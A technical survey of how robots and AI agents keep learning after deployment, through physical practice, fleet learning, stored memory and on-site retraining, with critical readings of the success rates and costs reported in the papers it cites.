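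Practice raised success far more than extra demonstrations did. For a policy pretrained on half of the available data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6 to 61.2 percent, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 percent. The three hours are clock time, and up to four robots may have practised at once, but even 12 robot-hours would be far less than 80. Practice is more efficient here because it produces data on this policy's own mistakes.

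### Using failures to find useful successes

Corrections require skilled operators who watch the robots and take over in time, and larger fleets need more of these operators. *SOP*'s fleet had ten robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes a method for up to 96 robots called Collective Experience Learning. People provide demonstrations and corrections only until there is a reasonable starting policy. After that, they just label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

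A label doesn't show which action caused a failure or what the robot should have done instead. The method gets around this by looking for robots that handled a similar moment well. Suppose a robot fails to put the lid on a phone box:

1. The program takes up to three seconds of the failed attempt, stopping a third of a second before its end, since the last frames may show only the aftermath.
2. It compares camera features and joint positions in this clip with those in the fleet's successful attempts, and finds the ten stretches that match best. A matching stretch can be up to twice as long as the clip, because robots work at different speeds.
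3. It extends each stretch by a second in both directions.
4. The policy trains on successful actions only, and it trains more often on those in the matching stretches.

Each short sequence of actions has a priority, which sets how often training uses it. After every search, the program updates it as follows:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap with the matching stretches

A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely within one matching stretch, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while the priority of a sequence that matches nothing falls to 0.44. The policy then trains on the matching sequence about three times as often as the other. If the robots stop failing at the lid, the extra priority fades.

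The table shows success rates in percent. Each rate for a policy is based on 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that were not used in training. The last column shows results for six people who each steered the robot through 20 trials.

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | After practice | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
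| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 75.0 |

The policies gained only one extra success on the flower task, but they improved greatly on the phone tasks. Testing on robots outside the training fleet strengthens the evaluation, because robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and hardware. The policies also beat the average operator on every task, although the operators varied widely. On phone packaging, one operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others in 19 each.

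Small fleets often made the policy worse. On phone packaging, the success rate fell from 79.2 percent to 50.8 percent with four robots and to 70.8 percent with eight. It rose to 86.7 percent with 16 robots, 92.5 percent with 32, 95.0 percent with 64 and 98.3 percent with 96. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment can't show whether the gains came from the extra robots or the extra data. Eight robots that practised for twelve times as long might do as well as 96, or they might do worse if the gains depend on variety among robots.

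The search for matching stretches seems to be essential. With 16 robots and no search, training drew evenly on all successes, and the policy reached only 64.2 percent, worse than where it started. Sending out new weights every 500 training updates gave 86.7 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for every 100 and 80.0 percent for every 1,500, so the fastest feedback was not the best for this method.

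*Learning from Fleet Experience* also reports better results than RECAP on all five tasks, including 98.3 against 75.0 percent on phone packaging. The comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms, because the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a day, whereas the RECAP policy trained for one round on 1,436. The RECAP policy also used a smaller value function than the original RECAP.

### Choosing what to practise

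All of these systems practise tasks that a person assigned. FIND, which Fang and colleagues built, lets the robot's record of failures guide the choice. Its arm has eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other: putting a cube in a bowl or taking it out, stacking or unstacking two cubes, opening or closing a drawer, and hanging up a mug or taking it down. Before each attempt, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. The program picks one of them at random, with

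weight = 1 − success rate over the last 20 attempts

and a small minimum weight, so that no task disappears from practice. If the possible tasks are closing the drawer (90 percent success), stacking the cubes (40 percent) and hanging the mug (50 percent), their weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, and their chances are 8, 50 and 42 percent. After the attempt, the vision-language model compares pictures from before and after and decides whether it succeeded.

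The VLA, π0.5, stays frozen. A small second network learns to adjust its actions, and the robot applies an adjustment only if another network predicts it will help. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent in tests that people judged. Without the preference for weak tasks, the robot improved much more slowly. The model that judged the attempts agreed with people on all 100 test pairs of pictures, and four other models that Fang and colleagues tried were right on 95 to 98 pairs.

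When a job consists of a chain of steps, a single weak step can spoil the result. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the whole job succeeds with a probability of roughly p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N. For example, if four steps each succeed 95 percent of the time and a fifth succeeds 40 percent of the time, the job succeeds 0.95⁴ × 0.4 = 33 percent of the time. Perfecting one of the four good steps raises that to 34 percent, while improving the weak step to 80 percent doubles it to 65 percent.

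*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning in a system called PARTS. A person watches the pretrained policy, finds the weak steps and defines success for each. The robot then practises only those steps, using a separate small network for each step to adjust the frozen VLA's behaviour. Coding agents write the programs that switch these networks on, judge the attempts and reset the scene.

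After a robot practiced plugging in a cable for 29 minutes, its success on the full cable task rose from 50 to 95 percent (10 to 19 out of 20 trials). Su and colleagues report that a two-armed robot's "complete-task success" rose from 32 to 61 percent, but this seems to be an average of two different measures. For sorting ten LEGO bricks, they report only the share of bricks sorted, which rose from 54 to 82 percent. For putting earbuds in a case, they report that full success quadrupled. An increase from 10 to 40 percent on the earbud task would match both averages, so the robot probably still failed at that task more often than not.

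FIND and PARTS both concentrate on weaknesses. *Deliberate Practice* (2026) warns that a robot which always practises its weakest skill may waste time on skills that are irrelevant or too hard to learn in the time available. This is less of a problem in FIND because people wrote the list of tasks and the VLA could already do them some of the time. In PARTS, a person chooses what to practise. Another rule is to practise whatever promises the most immediate improvement, but this can be short-sighted. In one of the test scenes in *Deliberate Practice*, the upper drawers block the lower ones, so the robot has to learn to close drawers before it can put anything in the lower ones. Practising closing drawers may not help at first, so a robot that plans only one round ahead might never start.

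Curiosity, which Parisi and Kanan recommended in 2019, needs no list of tasks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes ALAN, a robot from 2023 that explored two play kitchens. It favoured actions that changed objects and actions whose effects it was uncertain about. A robot like this could discover that a cupboard opens without being told about it, which FIND can't do. It could also waste time scattering rice, because the grains land slightly differently each time. Curiosity makes more sense before the robot's job is known, after which a list of tasks and a record of failures are probably the better guide.

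### What practice costs

The systems differ in how much of the work they leave to people.

| System | Judging success | Correcting mistakes | Resetting the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | People | People, in some attempts | People |
| SOP with HG-DAgger | Not needed for training | People | People |
| Collective Experience Learning | People | People, for the starting policy only | People |
| FIND | Vision-language model | Nobody | Next task starts from the current scene; a person helps if the robot is stuck |
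| PARTS | Programs; a person checks them for earbuds | Nobody | The robot if it can, otherwise a person |

Resets are probably the largest running cost. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour for lunch, and the robots finished about 24 attempts a minute. If a reset and a label together take 30 seconds, that would keep 12 people busy all day. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving. The other 31 were mostly waiting for a reset or otherwise paused, for a total of more than 200 robot-hours.

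Some part of the fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 8.3 of 660 robot-hours (1.3 percent) because the system restarts just the faulty robot and lets the others continue. *Learning from Fleet Experience* estimates, by replaying the recorded times, that the fleet would have collected only a third as much data if every update had waited for all the robots to finish an attempt.

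FIND needs few manual resets, but it does not eliminate them. In a six-hour run with 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 of those cases, the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. It never ran for more than 48 minutes without help, so nobody could have left it alone overnight, though one person could perhaps look after several such robots. The tasks also suit the method unusually well because one can undo another. Taking a cube out of a bowl, for example, restores the scene for putting it in. A robot could not restore the scene this way after an irreversible task such as making espresso.

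Automatic judging works best when success is easy to see. A lifted brick is obvious, but an earbud clicked into place looks almost the same as one resting on the case, so Su and colleagues had a person check the earbud labels. PARTS also needs someone to find the weak steps, define success and review the programs before practice begins. The 29 minutes for the cable don't include this work, resets or pauses for training.

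Published output figures can also hide the time lost to resets and failures. *SOP* reports attempts per hour without reset time and counts every finished attempt, including failures, so a robot that failed quickly would score well. RECAP's figures count only successes, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Corrections take time and are imperfect. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that corrections don't improve subtler qualities such as speed. Operators succeed anywhere from 5 to 19 times out of 20, so some corrections in a large fleet are bound to be poor.

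Practice can also damage the robot and its surroundings. Nine of the 30 faults in the 96-robot run began with hardware, such as a joint, a battery or a sensor. These occurred about once per 73 robot-hours, or once every nine eight-hour shifts for a single robot, and the longest took 72 minutes to clear. Not all of them come from wear. *Practice Is Not Free* points out that FIND and similar systems measure practice in attempts, so a gentle push on a drawer counts the same as forcing a plug into a socket. A better rule would divide the expected improvement by the full cost of an attempt. For example, if an hour on the plug gains 4 points and an hour on the drawer gains 3, but the plug wears out a gripper twice as fast, the drawer may be the better choice.

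The main systems all explore cautiously. RECAP relies on the randomness already in the policy and on operators who demonstrate something better. PARTS limits its adjustments to a few kinds of movement, such as how far the gripper closes, and FIND falls back on the original VLA when an adjustment looks unhelpful. This caution protects the hardware, but the starting policy has to succeed some of the time because, as with GRPO in simulation, a robot that always fails learns little or nothing from trying again.

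### Whether the robots kept their old skills

None of these experiments tested whether a robot that had learned one task from its own attempts could still do it after learning a second. By that standard, most of the results are one-off tuning to a fixed set of tasks.

RECAP trains a separate specialist for each task. Each round restarts from the pretrained checkpoint and uses all the data for that task, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift. This is a sensible way to train a robot to operate an espresso machine well, and restarting should prevent a loss of plasticity from building up over the rounds. The pretrained model could do many other tasks, but the reported tests don't cover whether the espresso specialist still can. Collective Experience Learning also trains a separate policy for each task.

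SOP comes closest to continual learning, since one policy keeps changing as data arrive and has to stay good at three kinds of work. But the training mixture included all three in equal shares throughout, so the experiment is more like joint training than learning tasks in sequence. *SOP* lists learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open question.

FIND and PARTS avoid the problem by freezing the VLA. Switching off the small networks would restore the old policy unchanged, which is a considerable advantage for a robot in service. FIND's minimum weight also keeps it testing skills it has mastered, so it can detect if one gets worse. However, PARTS needs a separate network and set of rules for each new weak step, and the VLA itself never improves.

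There are signs that the problem is real. Su and colleagues also tested EXPO-FT, a method that updates the VLA itself and learns only from success on the whole job. It ended up below the policy it started from, and it sometimes damaged the robot's ability to unplug the cable, which had been reliable before. (They ran it without the human corrections that its designers use.)

*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a more dramatic case in its tests of starting policies. A policy trained on demonstrations assembled a stool in 63.3 percent of trials, but after further training on corrections from a single robot, it succeeded in only 1.7 percent. Phone charging fell from 15.8 to 0.8 percent, though results on the flower and T-shirt tasks improved. The paper suggests that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot and one operator. Forgetting is another possible explanation, because this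 stage trained only on the corrections, without the original demonstrations. The later practice stage also left out the earlier human data, which may partly explain why small fleets made performance worse. In *SOP*, where old demonstrations always made up at least a fifth of the training data, a single robot was enough to reach 80.5 percent on restocking. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but adding old demonstrations to a small fleet's training would be an easy way to test whether they prevent the decline.

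Training robots on their own data may reduce forgetting. Pari and colleagues' explanation of forgetting implies that a policy trained on its own successes should stay closer to its old behaviour than one that copies a person, and Hu and colleagues found almost no forgetting when simulated robots learned this way. If this holds on hardware, Collective Experience Learning should forget less than HG-DAgger when both go through the same sequence of tasks. Researchers could test this by training a fleet to fold T-shirts, then charge phones, then assemble stools, and checking its performance on all three tasks after each stage. At seven or eight hours of practice per task, the experiment would take three long days.

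Some related systems do routinely check for lost skills. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), an agent practises in simulation and revises a shared library of skills before a physical robot uses them. The program accepts a revision only if average success rises and no single task drops by more than 20 points. This limit is loose, since a task could fall from 100 to 80 percent and still pass. If each revision is compared only with the one before, three such drops would leave the task at 40 percent. Comparing each task's score with its best earlier score would limit the total drop to 20 points.

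## Agents that learn through memory while the model stays fixed

Some of the robots that practised on their own kept their large model frozen and trained a small network beside it. An agent can also learn without any training, by storing its experience outside the model as text, images or program code and reading the relevant parts before it acts.

### How an agent learns without training

Suppose a general model of this kind controlled the picking arm, and the arm dropped a cardboard tube. Learning from the mistake would take five steps:

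1. **Record.** A program saves the camera images, the commands and the result.
2. **Select.** A filter keeps the dropped tube and the retry that worked, and discards the hours in which nothing unusual happened.
3. **Summarise.** The model writes a short note, such as "Long tubes roll when the gripper comes in from the side, so lower it from above."
4. **Retrieve.** When another tube arrives, a search finds the note and adds it to the model's context, the text and images that the model receives as input.
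5. **Act.** The model chooses a movement with the note in view, and the program records how it went.

The software that does this work around a model, called a harness, can store procedures as well as notes. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a design for robots with fixed weights, keeps new behaviours in a skill library and their context, failures and repairs in a separate memory.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for agents that do professional work, covers training and memory with one formula:

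(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything stored outside them, e for the new experience and U for the update procedure. Sequential fine-tuning changes only θ. Replay changes both θ and s, because its buffer is part of s. An agent that learns through memory changes only s.

Keeping the model fixed rules out forgetting in the weights. Adding a note about tubes doesn't change how the model handles boxes, whereas the two-armed robot lost most of its old skills when it trained on new ones without replay. An owner can also delete a bad note, while removing one bad lesson from the weights usually means going back to an older copy and losing everything the model has learned since.

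Storing knowledge in notes creates other problems. A note may be wrong, or go out of date when someone fits a new gripper. The search may miss it, and the robot then fails just as if it had forgotten. The context also has a size limit, and the model has to reread the notes at every step. If the notes take up 5,000 tokens and a task needs 75 decisions, the model processes 375,000 extra tokens per task, whereas knowledge in the weights adds none.

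### One robot's memory of a day

*Learning to Live* describes AgiBot's system LIFE (Lifelong Intelligence from Experience), which is mostly about what to keep and how to find it again. Small models called RoboBeats, with 0.8 to 4 billion weights, process about one camera frame a second. They check whether conditions the agent has set, such as "someone opens a door", are met and whether anything new has happened. Each condition gets a score between 0 and 1. The condition switches on when its score reaches 0.5 and off when it falls below 0.3, so that small fluctuations don't trigger it repeatedly. If the scores in successive seconds are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.2, the condition counts as true from the second score through the fourth.

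Only the frames that pass this filter go to a larger model, which describes them for the memory. On questions about at least 20 minutes of video, selecting frames this way was 5.2 percentage points more accurate than keeping the same number of frames at regular intervals.

The memory stores each selected image with its description, time and, where available, the robot's position. Keeping the image helps because the description leaves out whatever seemed unimportant at the time. For example, if room numbers weren't recorded, a program can later read them from the saved images and add them to the index.

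When the existing search tools can't answer a question, a coding agent writes a new tool. One such tool counted how many booths like the one in a photo the robot had seen. Its first version counted a booth twice if the robot passed it twice, and the final version merged sightings by position and time. In a test on later questions, with no further changes to the tools, the agent was right in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 9 of 15 without the new tools. Five of the six extra successes came from a single question about the length of a patrol.

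In October 2026, AgiBot also recorded 24 hours of video from a robot in an office building. It later built a memory from the video and asked six questions three times each, including who owned two cups left in a meeting room. The memory held 1,296 images, an average of one for every 67 seconds of video. AgiBot compared the system with a coding agent that used the same model to answer the questions.

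| System | Points out of 30 | Seconds per answer | Input tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the video | 24 | 962 | 4.39 million |
| Coding agent with the video and the memory | 28.5 | 555 | 3.06 million |
| LIFE | 29.5 | 81 | 0.17 million |

The speed is more impressive than the extra points. The coding agent with only the video lost some points because it found the right person but didn't look up the name in the registration photos. Six questions are also too few to tell whether the difference between 28.5 and 29.5 is meaningful. The times don't include building the memory, which the owner does once.

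Another question shows how an entry can go stale. At 12:30 a man asked where his jacket was, and LIFE correctly pointed to a chair in the pantry, where the robot had seen it at 12:18. The man later came back for the jacket. If the robot hadn't seen this, its memory would still place the jacket on the chair. LIFE can return the latest view of a place alongside the best match, but *Learning to Live* lists conflicts between old and new information as an open problem. The test was also a replay, so the robot never had to act on an answer and discover that it was out of date.

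### Household tasks on a precomputed graph

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience with simple chores helps with harder ones. Its simulated home has 168 basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and 100 advanced tasks that combine parts of several basic ones. The shortest solution takes 6 steps for a basic task and 12 for an advanced one, and the agent may take up to three more steps in the test.

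Before each advanced task, the agent attempted two related basic tasks. Its context then included either the full record of those attempts or a summary the agent had written. The table gives success rates on the advanced tasks, in percent, for eight combinations of two models and four harnesses.

| | No experience | Full record | Own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3 | 16 | 22 |
| Average | 8 | 35 | 30 |
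| Highest | 12 | 52 | 38 |

The gain is large, but almost all of it comes from the first example. In another test with one model and two harnesses, a single basic task raised success from 8–10 percent to 28–40 percent, and using up to six tasks brought no consistent further improvement.

One explanation is that the agents mostly learned how the simulator works. Every basic action takes three steps, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up. A single example shows this pattern, and an agent that doesn't know it soon uses up its three spare steps. The agents with experience did choose far fewer actions that were impossible at that moment. Huang and colleagues instead suggest that current agents can't extract enough new information from further examples, and both explanations could be true.

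The test is also offline, much like the image benchmarks. Huang and colleagues computed a graph of possible situations in advance, each with a picture and a list of actions for the agent to choose from, so nothing unplanned happens, such as a cup slipping. They also chose which basic tasks the agent should see, so it never had to search a large memory for the useful ones.

### General models that control real robots

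Physical robots are a harder test. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, connected OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra to robot arms through a system called GPT-Policy. The model, which had no training on the tasks, uses images of the scene to generate a movement command, and ordinary control software checks and executes it.

Without a demonstration, the robot failed all three attempts at picking up a towel and all three at picking up a notebook. When its context included a video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each. It also failed all three attempts at unscrewing a bottle cap without a demonstration, but succeeded twice with a video of a robot and all three times when the context also included that robot's recorded movements. Video alone didn't help with the hardest task, unplugging a plug and putting it back.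 The result with recorded movements is unclear for that task because the paper reports two successes in its table but zero in its text.

The samples are tiny and people supplied the demonstrations, so the experiments are stronger evidence that context can steer a robot than that a robot can build up its own experience. Running the robot this way was slow and expensive. With the video, picking up the towel took an average of 77 decisions and 19 minutes, or about 15 seconds per decision, and one successful run used about 5 million tokens. The robot's two arms also collided repeatedly.

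*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXP, a system in which the robot learns from its own attempts. LEXP also uses GPT-6 Astra with fixed weights. It stores each lesson with the conditions under which it applies, its limits and the evidence for it. If a lesson conflicts with what the cameras show, the cameras take precedence, which is a sensible defence against outdated lessons. A separate planner splits the task into steps and tracks progress.

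Over 12 tasks with three trials each, the robot succeeded in 2 of 36 trials with no memory, 19 with a record of its earlier observations and actions, and 23 with LEXP. Most of the gain came from the plain record, which is not very surprising, since a robot without one can't tell what it has just tried. The four additional successes with LEXP could easily be due to chance.

A smaller comparison on three of the tasks is more favourable to stored lessons. The full system succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, compared with 3 without stored lessons and 4 without the planner. In one series, the robot had to move bread with tongs whose tips it couldn't see. It tried a better view after 333 seconds in the first episode, and after 88 and 83 seconds in the next two, when it had a note about the problem.

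Stored programs could make such robots faster. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a robot had to press an elevator button. Records of an earlier success cut the average time by 69 percent in simulation, and experience from the simulator cut it by 50 percent on the physical robot. Without prompting, the model also wrote a short program that used camera images to correct the movement. Such a program can make small corrections without a new decision from the model each time.

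### Software agents over long sequences of jobs

Software agents are easier than robots to test over long sequences of tasks because nobody has to reset a physical environment. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave small language models about 1,400 tasks involving databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). The agent's context contained its most recent successes, whether or not they were relevant. The table gives success in percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

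| Past successes in context | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 43 | 28 |
| 1 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| 4 | 73 | 50 | 33 |
| 16 | 75 | 50 | Out of memory |
| 64 | 78 | 44 | Out of memory |

Database records are short, so the agent could use many of them. The other two kinds of task produce long records, and the benefit of using more soon faded or the computer ran out of memory. A stronger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, scored 82 percent on the database tasks with no examples and 74 percent with 32 examples.

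Zheng and colleagues got better results by splitting the examples into groups, running the model once per group and taking a vote. With 16 database examples, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the average input fell from 17,874 tokens to 2,888. If that average is per run, as it seems to be, 16 runs would use about 46,000 tokens. Grouping therefore avoids the memory limit but probably uses more tokens in total.

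Newer tests cover more kinds of work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several, including sequences of programming issues and forecasts of world events. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents with frozen models work through 120 professional assignments of five levels each, and must pass each level to reach the next. The best agent passed 47.7 percent of the levels. That score depends on professional skill as well as learning, so it is a poor measure of memory alone.

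In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the same tasks twice, once with a fresh start for each task and once in long sessions where the agent kept its conversation and files. The tasks were personal-assistant jobs, up to 20 per session, and 420 programming issues, up to 40 per session. Compared with fresh starts, the long sessions hardly changed the average scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three models wrote 20 to 60 percent fewer tokens in the long sessions.

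Reusing saved scripts also spread mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on the disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks that might have involved more contacts. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for runs that used scripts that checked whether they had everything. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks could explain part of the gap.

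When Froger and colleagues raised the context limit from 200,000 to 1 million tokens on the programming issues, so that the models could keep most of their history word for word, all three models did worse and ended up 4.3 to 15.1 points below their fresh-start scores. With a limit of 32,000 tokens on the assistant tasks, the harness had to summarise so often that details got lost.

### Whether memory is enough

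One view is that memory can handle most of what a deployed agent has to learn, because most of it is facts and procedures. The opposing view is that fine motor skill and deeper adaptation require changing the model's weights.

The evidence for memory is good where the agent needs to recall something specific, such as where a jacket is or how a database query goes. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared memory and training more directly. Their agents solved grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns one pattern of coloured squares into another. An agent paid one point for each wrong answer and for each worked example it asked for, and 16 points if it failed. After 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent and tested it on new puzzles with the same rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. They measured

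saving = (cost without learning − cost with learning) / cost without learning.

If an agent with no memory pays 8 points per puzzle and one with memory pays 6, the saving is 25 percent.

| What the agent keeps | Saving on familiar rules (%) | Saving on new rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, its own notes | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes with expert instructions | 74 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, one program per rule | 81 | 5 |
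| Qwen3.5-9B, one program per rule | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained to imitate GLM | 57 | 29 |

Stored programs worked best for rules the agent had already met, and only training clearly helped with new ones. Notes of every kind, including those GLM wrote for Qwen in some runs, helped little or not at all with new rules, so the stronger teacher doesn't explain training's advantage.

This is the best evidence that deeper adaptation needs weight changes, but it comes from fairly small models and puzzles designed to require almost no outside knowledge. In a kitchen, a general model can connect a note about one drawer to what it has already learned about drawers. The training also depended on having a better model to copy. Lenton and colleagues failed when they tried to train Qwen by reinforcement learning or on its own output, so an agent without such a teacher might not have gained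 anything.

Results for fine motor skill are mixed. Zeng and colleagues' robot, using GPT-6-Astra, picked up cable ties, keys and a hex key in 8 of 9 trials when it had a record of its own attempts, and in none without it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of record and failed every trial. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) reports that GPT-6-Astra, with touch sensors and a written summary of expert experience, did better than policies trained for such work. Precise movement therefore doesn't always require new weights if the model is strong enough and has time to correct itself.

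But the robot never managed to fold a towel or sweep with two arms, with or without LEXP. Zhu and colleagues' robot, which trained on 500 demonstrations, scored at least 95 out of 100 at folding a towel with one arm. The robots and scoring differ, but the gap is large. GPT-Policy is also too slow for an arm that makes 1,000 picks an hour. Such an arm has 3.6 seconds for each pick, less than a quarter of the time GPT-Policy needed for one decision. A faster policy could be given a note that a worn suction cup leaks, but it would still have to move differently in response, and it may never have learned how.

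Developers can also update weights during use, as AgiBot did with its fleet. However, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that no such loop yet runs without a human. Lenton and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement for software, with one model learning from two or four users at once. With more users, the model saw more varied puzzles and got better at new ones, even though each user's stream stayed the same length.

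Training can also improve how an agent uses its memory. Froger and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning in long sessions, where the reward for each task also depended on the results of later tasks. On programming issues, which the training didn't include, the model scored 6.0 points lower in long sessions than when it started each issue fresh. The gap was 21.9 points after ordinary training on single tasks. The model trained in long sessions also ran more tests on its own code, which is useful when an agent reuses old scripts.

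For a robot, combining memory with training seems most practical. *CAPEX* (2026) describes a system in which a general model with fixed weights attempts a task using a short memory that holds at most two earlier successes and eight entries on how reliable each phase of the task has been. Every success also becomes a demonstration for training a separate, faster robot policy. The robot can start work before anyone has trained a policy for the task, and the slow general model only has to succeed often enough to provide the demonstrations. The faster policy would still need replay whenever it learned another task.

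## Robots in service, and how their updates are tested and released

The commercial robots that companies have publicly described mostly run a fixed policy until their supplier releases a new one. A few research robots have kept learning where they work, in one case for weeks. Nearly all the figures come from whoever built or sold the robot, so it matters what they counted.

### Four weeks without an expert

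STRANDS was a European project that put wheeled robots into two workplaces. In an English office, they checked fire doors and watched for unusual movement. In a Viennese care home, they guided visitors, showed the daily menu on a screen and helped with walking therapy. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports 104 days of operation over four deployments.

| | Care 2014 | Office 2014 | Care 2015 | Office 2015 |
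|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days | 28 days |
| Number of runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks (%) | 39 | 18 | 54 | 51 |

A run ended when the robot failed beyond recovery or needed an expert. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) reports that the longest run of a comparable system, from the robotics laboratory Willow Garage, lasted 13 days.

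Ordinary engineering faults ended most of the runs. In 2014 the project's own software kept crashing or locking up. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in that software, four because of faults in other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

People could still help the robot during the 28 days. When it bumped into something, a safety switch cut its drive, and it asked anyone nearby to push it clear. In 2015 the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from bumps, blocked routes and thick carpet. In 900 of them, no new failure followed within a minute or a metre. That is about 14 successful recoveries a day, some of which depended on a passer-by.

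The robots learned three things on site. For each stretch of their route, they recorded how long it took and how often they got through, then planned around the bad stretches. Suppose a doorway takes 40 seconds but blocks the robot 30 percent of the time, which adds two minutes. The expected time is 40 + 0.3 × 120 = 76 seconds. A detour that takes 60 seconds and fails 2 percent of the time, with the same delay, averages about 62 seconds, so the robot should take the detour.

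In the care home, the robot also learned when and where people used its screen, and the number of uses per day rose. Hawes and colleagues had no control group, so the rise may have come from residents getting used to the robot. In the office, the robot learned to recognise common walking patterns from the first fifth of a person's path. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches, rose from 0.29 with one week of data to 0.53 with five. Most of the gain came in the second week.

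This learning was modest, since the map of the walls stayed fixed and the robots only updated simple statistical models on top of it. There was little risk of catastrophic forgetting, because a new record for one doorway doesn't overwrite the records for others.

### Robots that retrain their policies on site

Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025), in *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, changed the policy itself. Their model, LiReN, first learned to navigate by reinforcement learning on recorded data from many robots. It then continued training while the robot drove, using data from the place where it was deployed. A supervising program chose destinations, sent the robot to charge, freed it when it got stuck and kept it out of forbidden zones.

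According to the *LiReN* project page, the robot at first sometimes hit obstacles that were hard to see against the background, but it drove without collisions after training on site. This is evidence that on-site training can work, but the page doesn't give the hours of driving or the number of collisions needed to judge how reliable it is.

Other navigation robots have learned in similar ways. *SELFI* (2024) reports that a pretrained policy learned new behaviour within two hours of reinforcement learning in its target environment. In *AllDayNav* (2026), a four-legged robot improved by exploring a laboratory, a living room and a home. According to the project page, the robot collected sensor data on site but sent it over a 5G link to a remote server, where the learning ran.

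An older system, described in *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation* (Liu et al., 2020), did all its computation on the robot. It identified its own poor decisions, looked for similar situations that it had handled well, and trained on those. It adapted to new environments without forgetting earlier ones, but it would learn nothing if its original controller did badly everywhere. Robot arms that learn from their own attempts have the same limit.

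Navigation is probably the easiest task to start with. A robot that has reached the end of a corridor can drive back, so nobody has to reset the scene, and a bumper or distance sensor can detect most failures.

### What companies report

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers, Ultra and Weave, whose robots run its VLAs. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One of them worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy, with staff taking over remotely when it got stuck. The account doesn't define autonomy or give the length of the shift. If the figure is a share of time, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human control. If it is a share of items, and the robot packed 150 an hour, people would have helped with about 43 of the 1,200 items packed in eight hours.

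Results from one shift also can't show how much shifts vary, and a supplier has little reason to publish a bad one. High autonomy can still require constant supervision. According to the 2018 survey, a car called ARGO drove itself for 94 percent of a 1,200-mile trip, leaving the driver to handle the other 72 miles.

Weave's robots fold laundry, including at a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to pretraining, repeated missed grasps per load fell by 42 percent and interventions by 50 percent. The account doesn't give the number of loads, so it is unclear whether chance could explain these drops. For example, chance could easily explain a drop from 16 interventions to 8 if only one load was tested with each model, but almost certainly not if those were averages over ten loads with each.

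In both cases, the improvement came through a new release. Ultra reports gains with each generation of the model, and its staff's corrections become data for the next one. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that has let other companies do something similar since October 2026. They upload data, fine-tune a model on Physical Intelligence's computers and usually run it there too, although some early users had trouble with their network connections.

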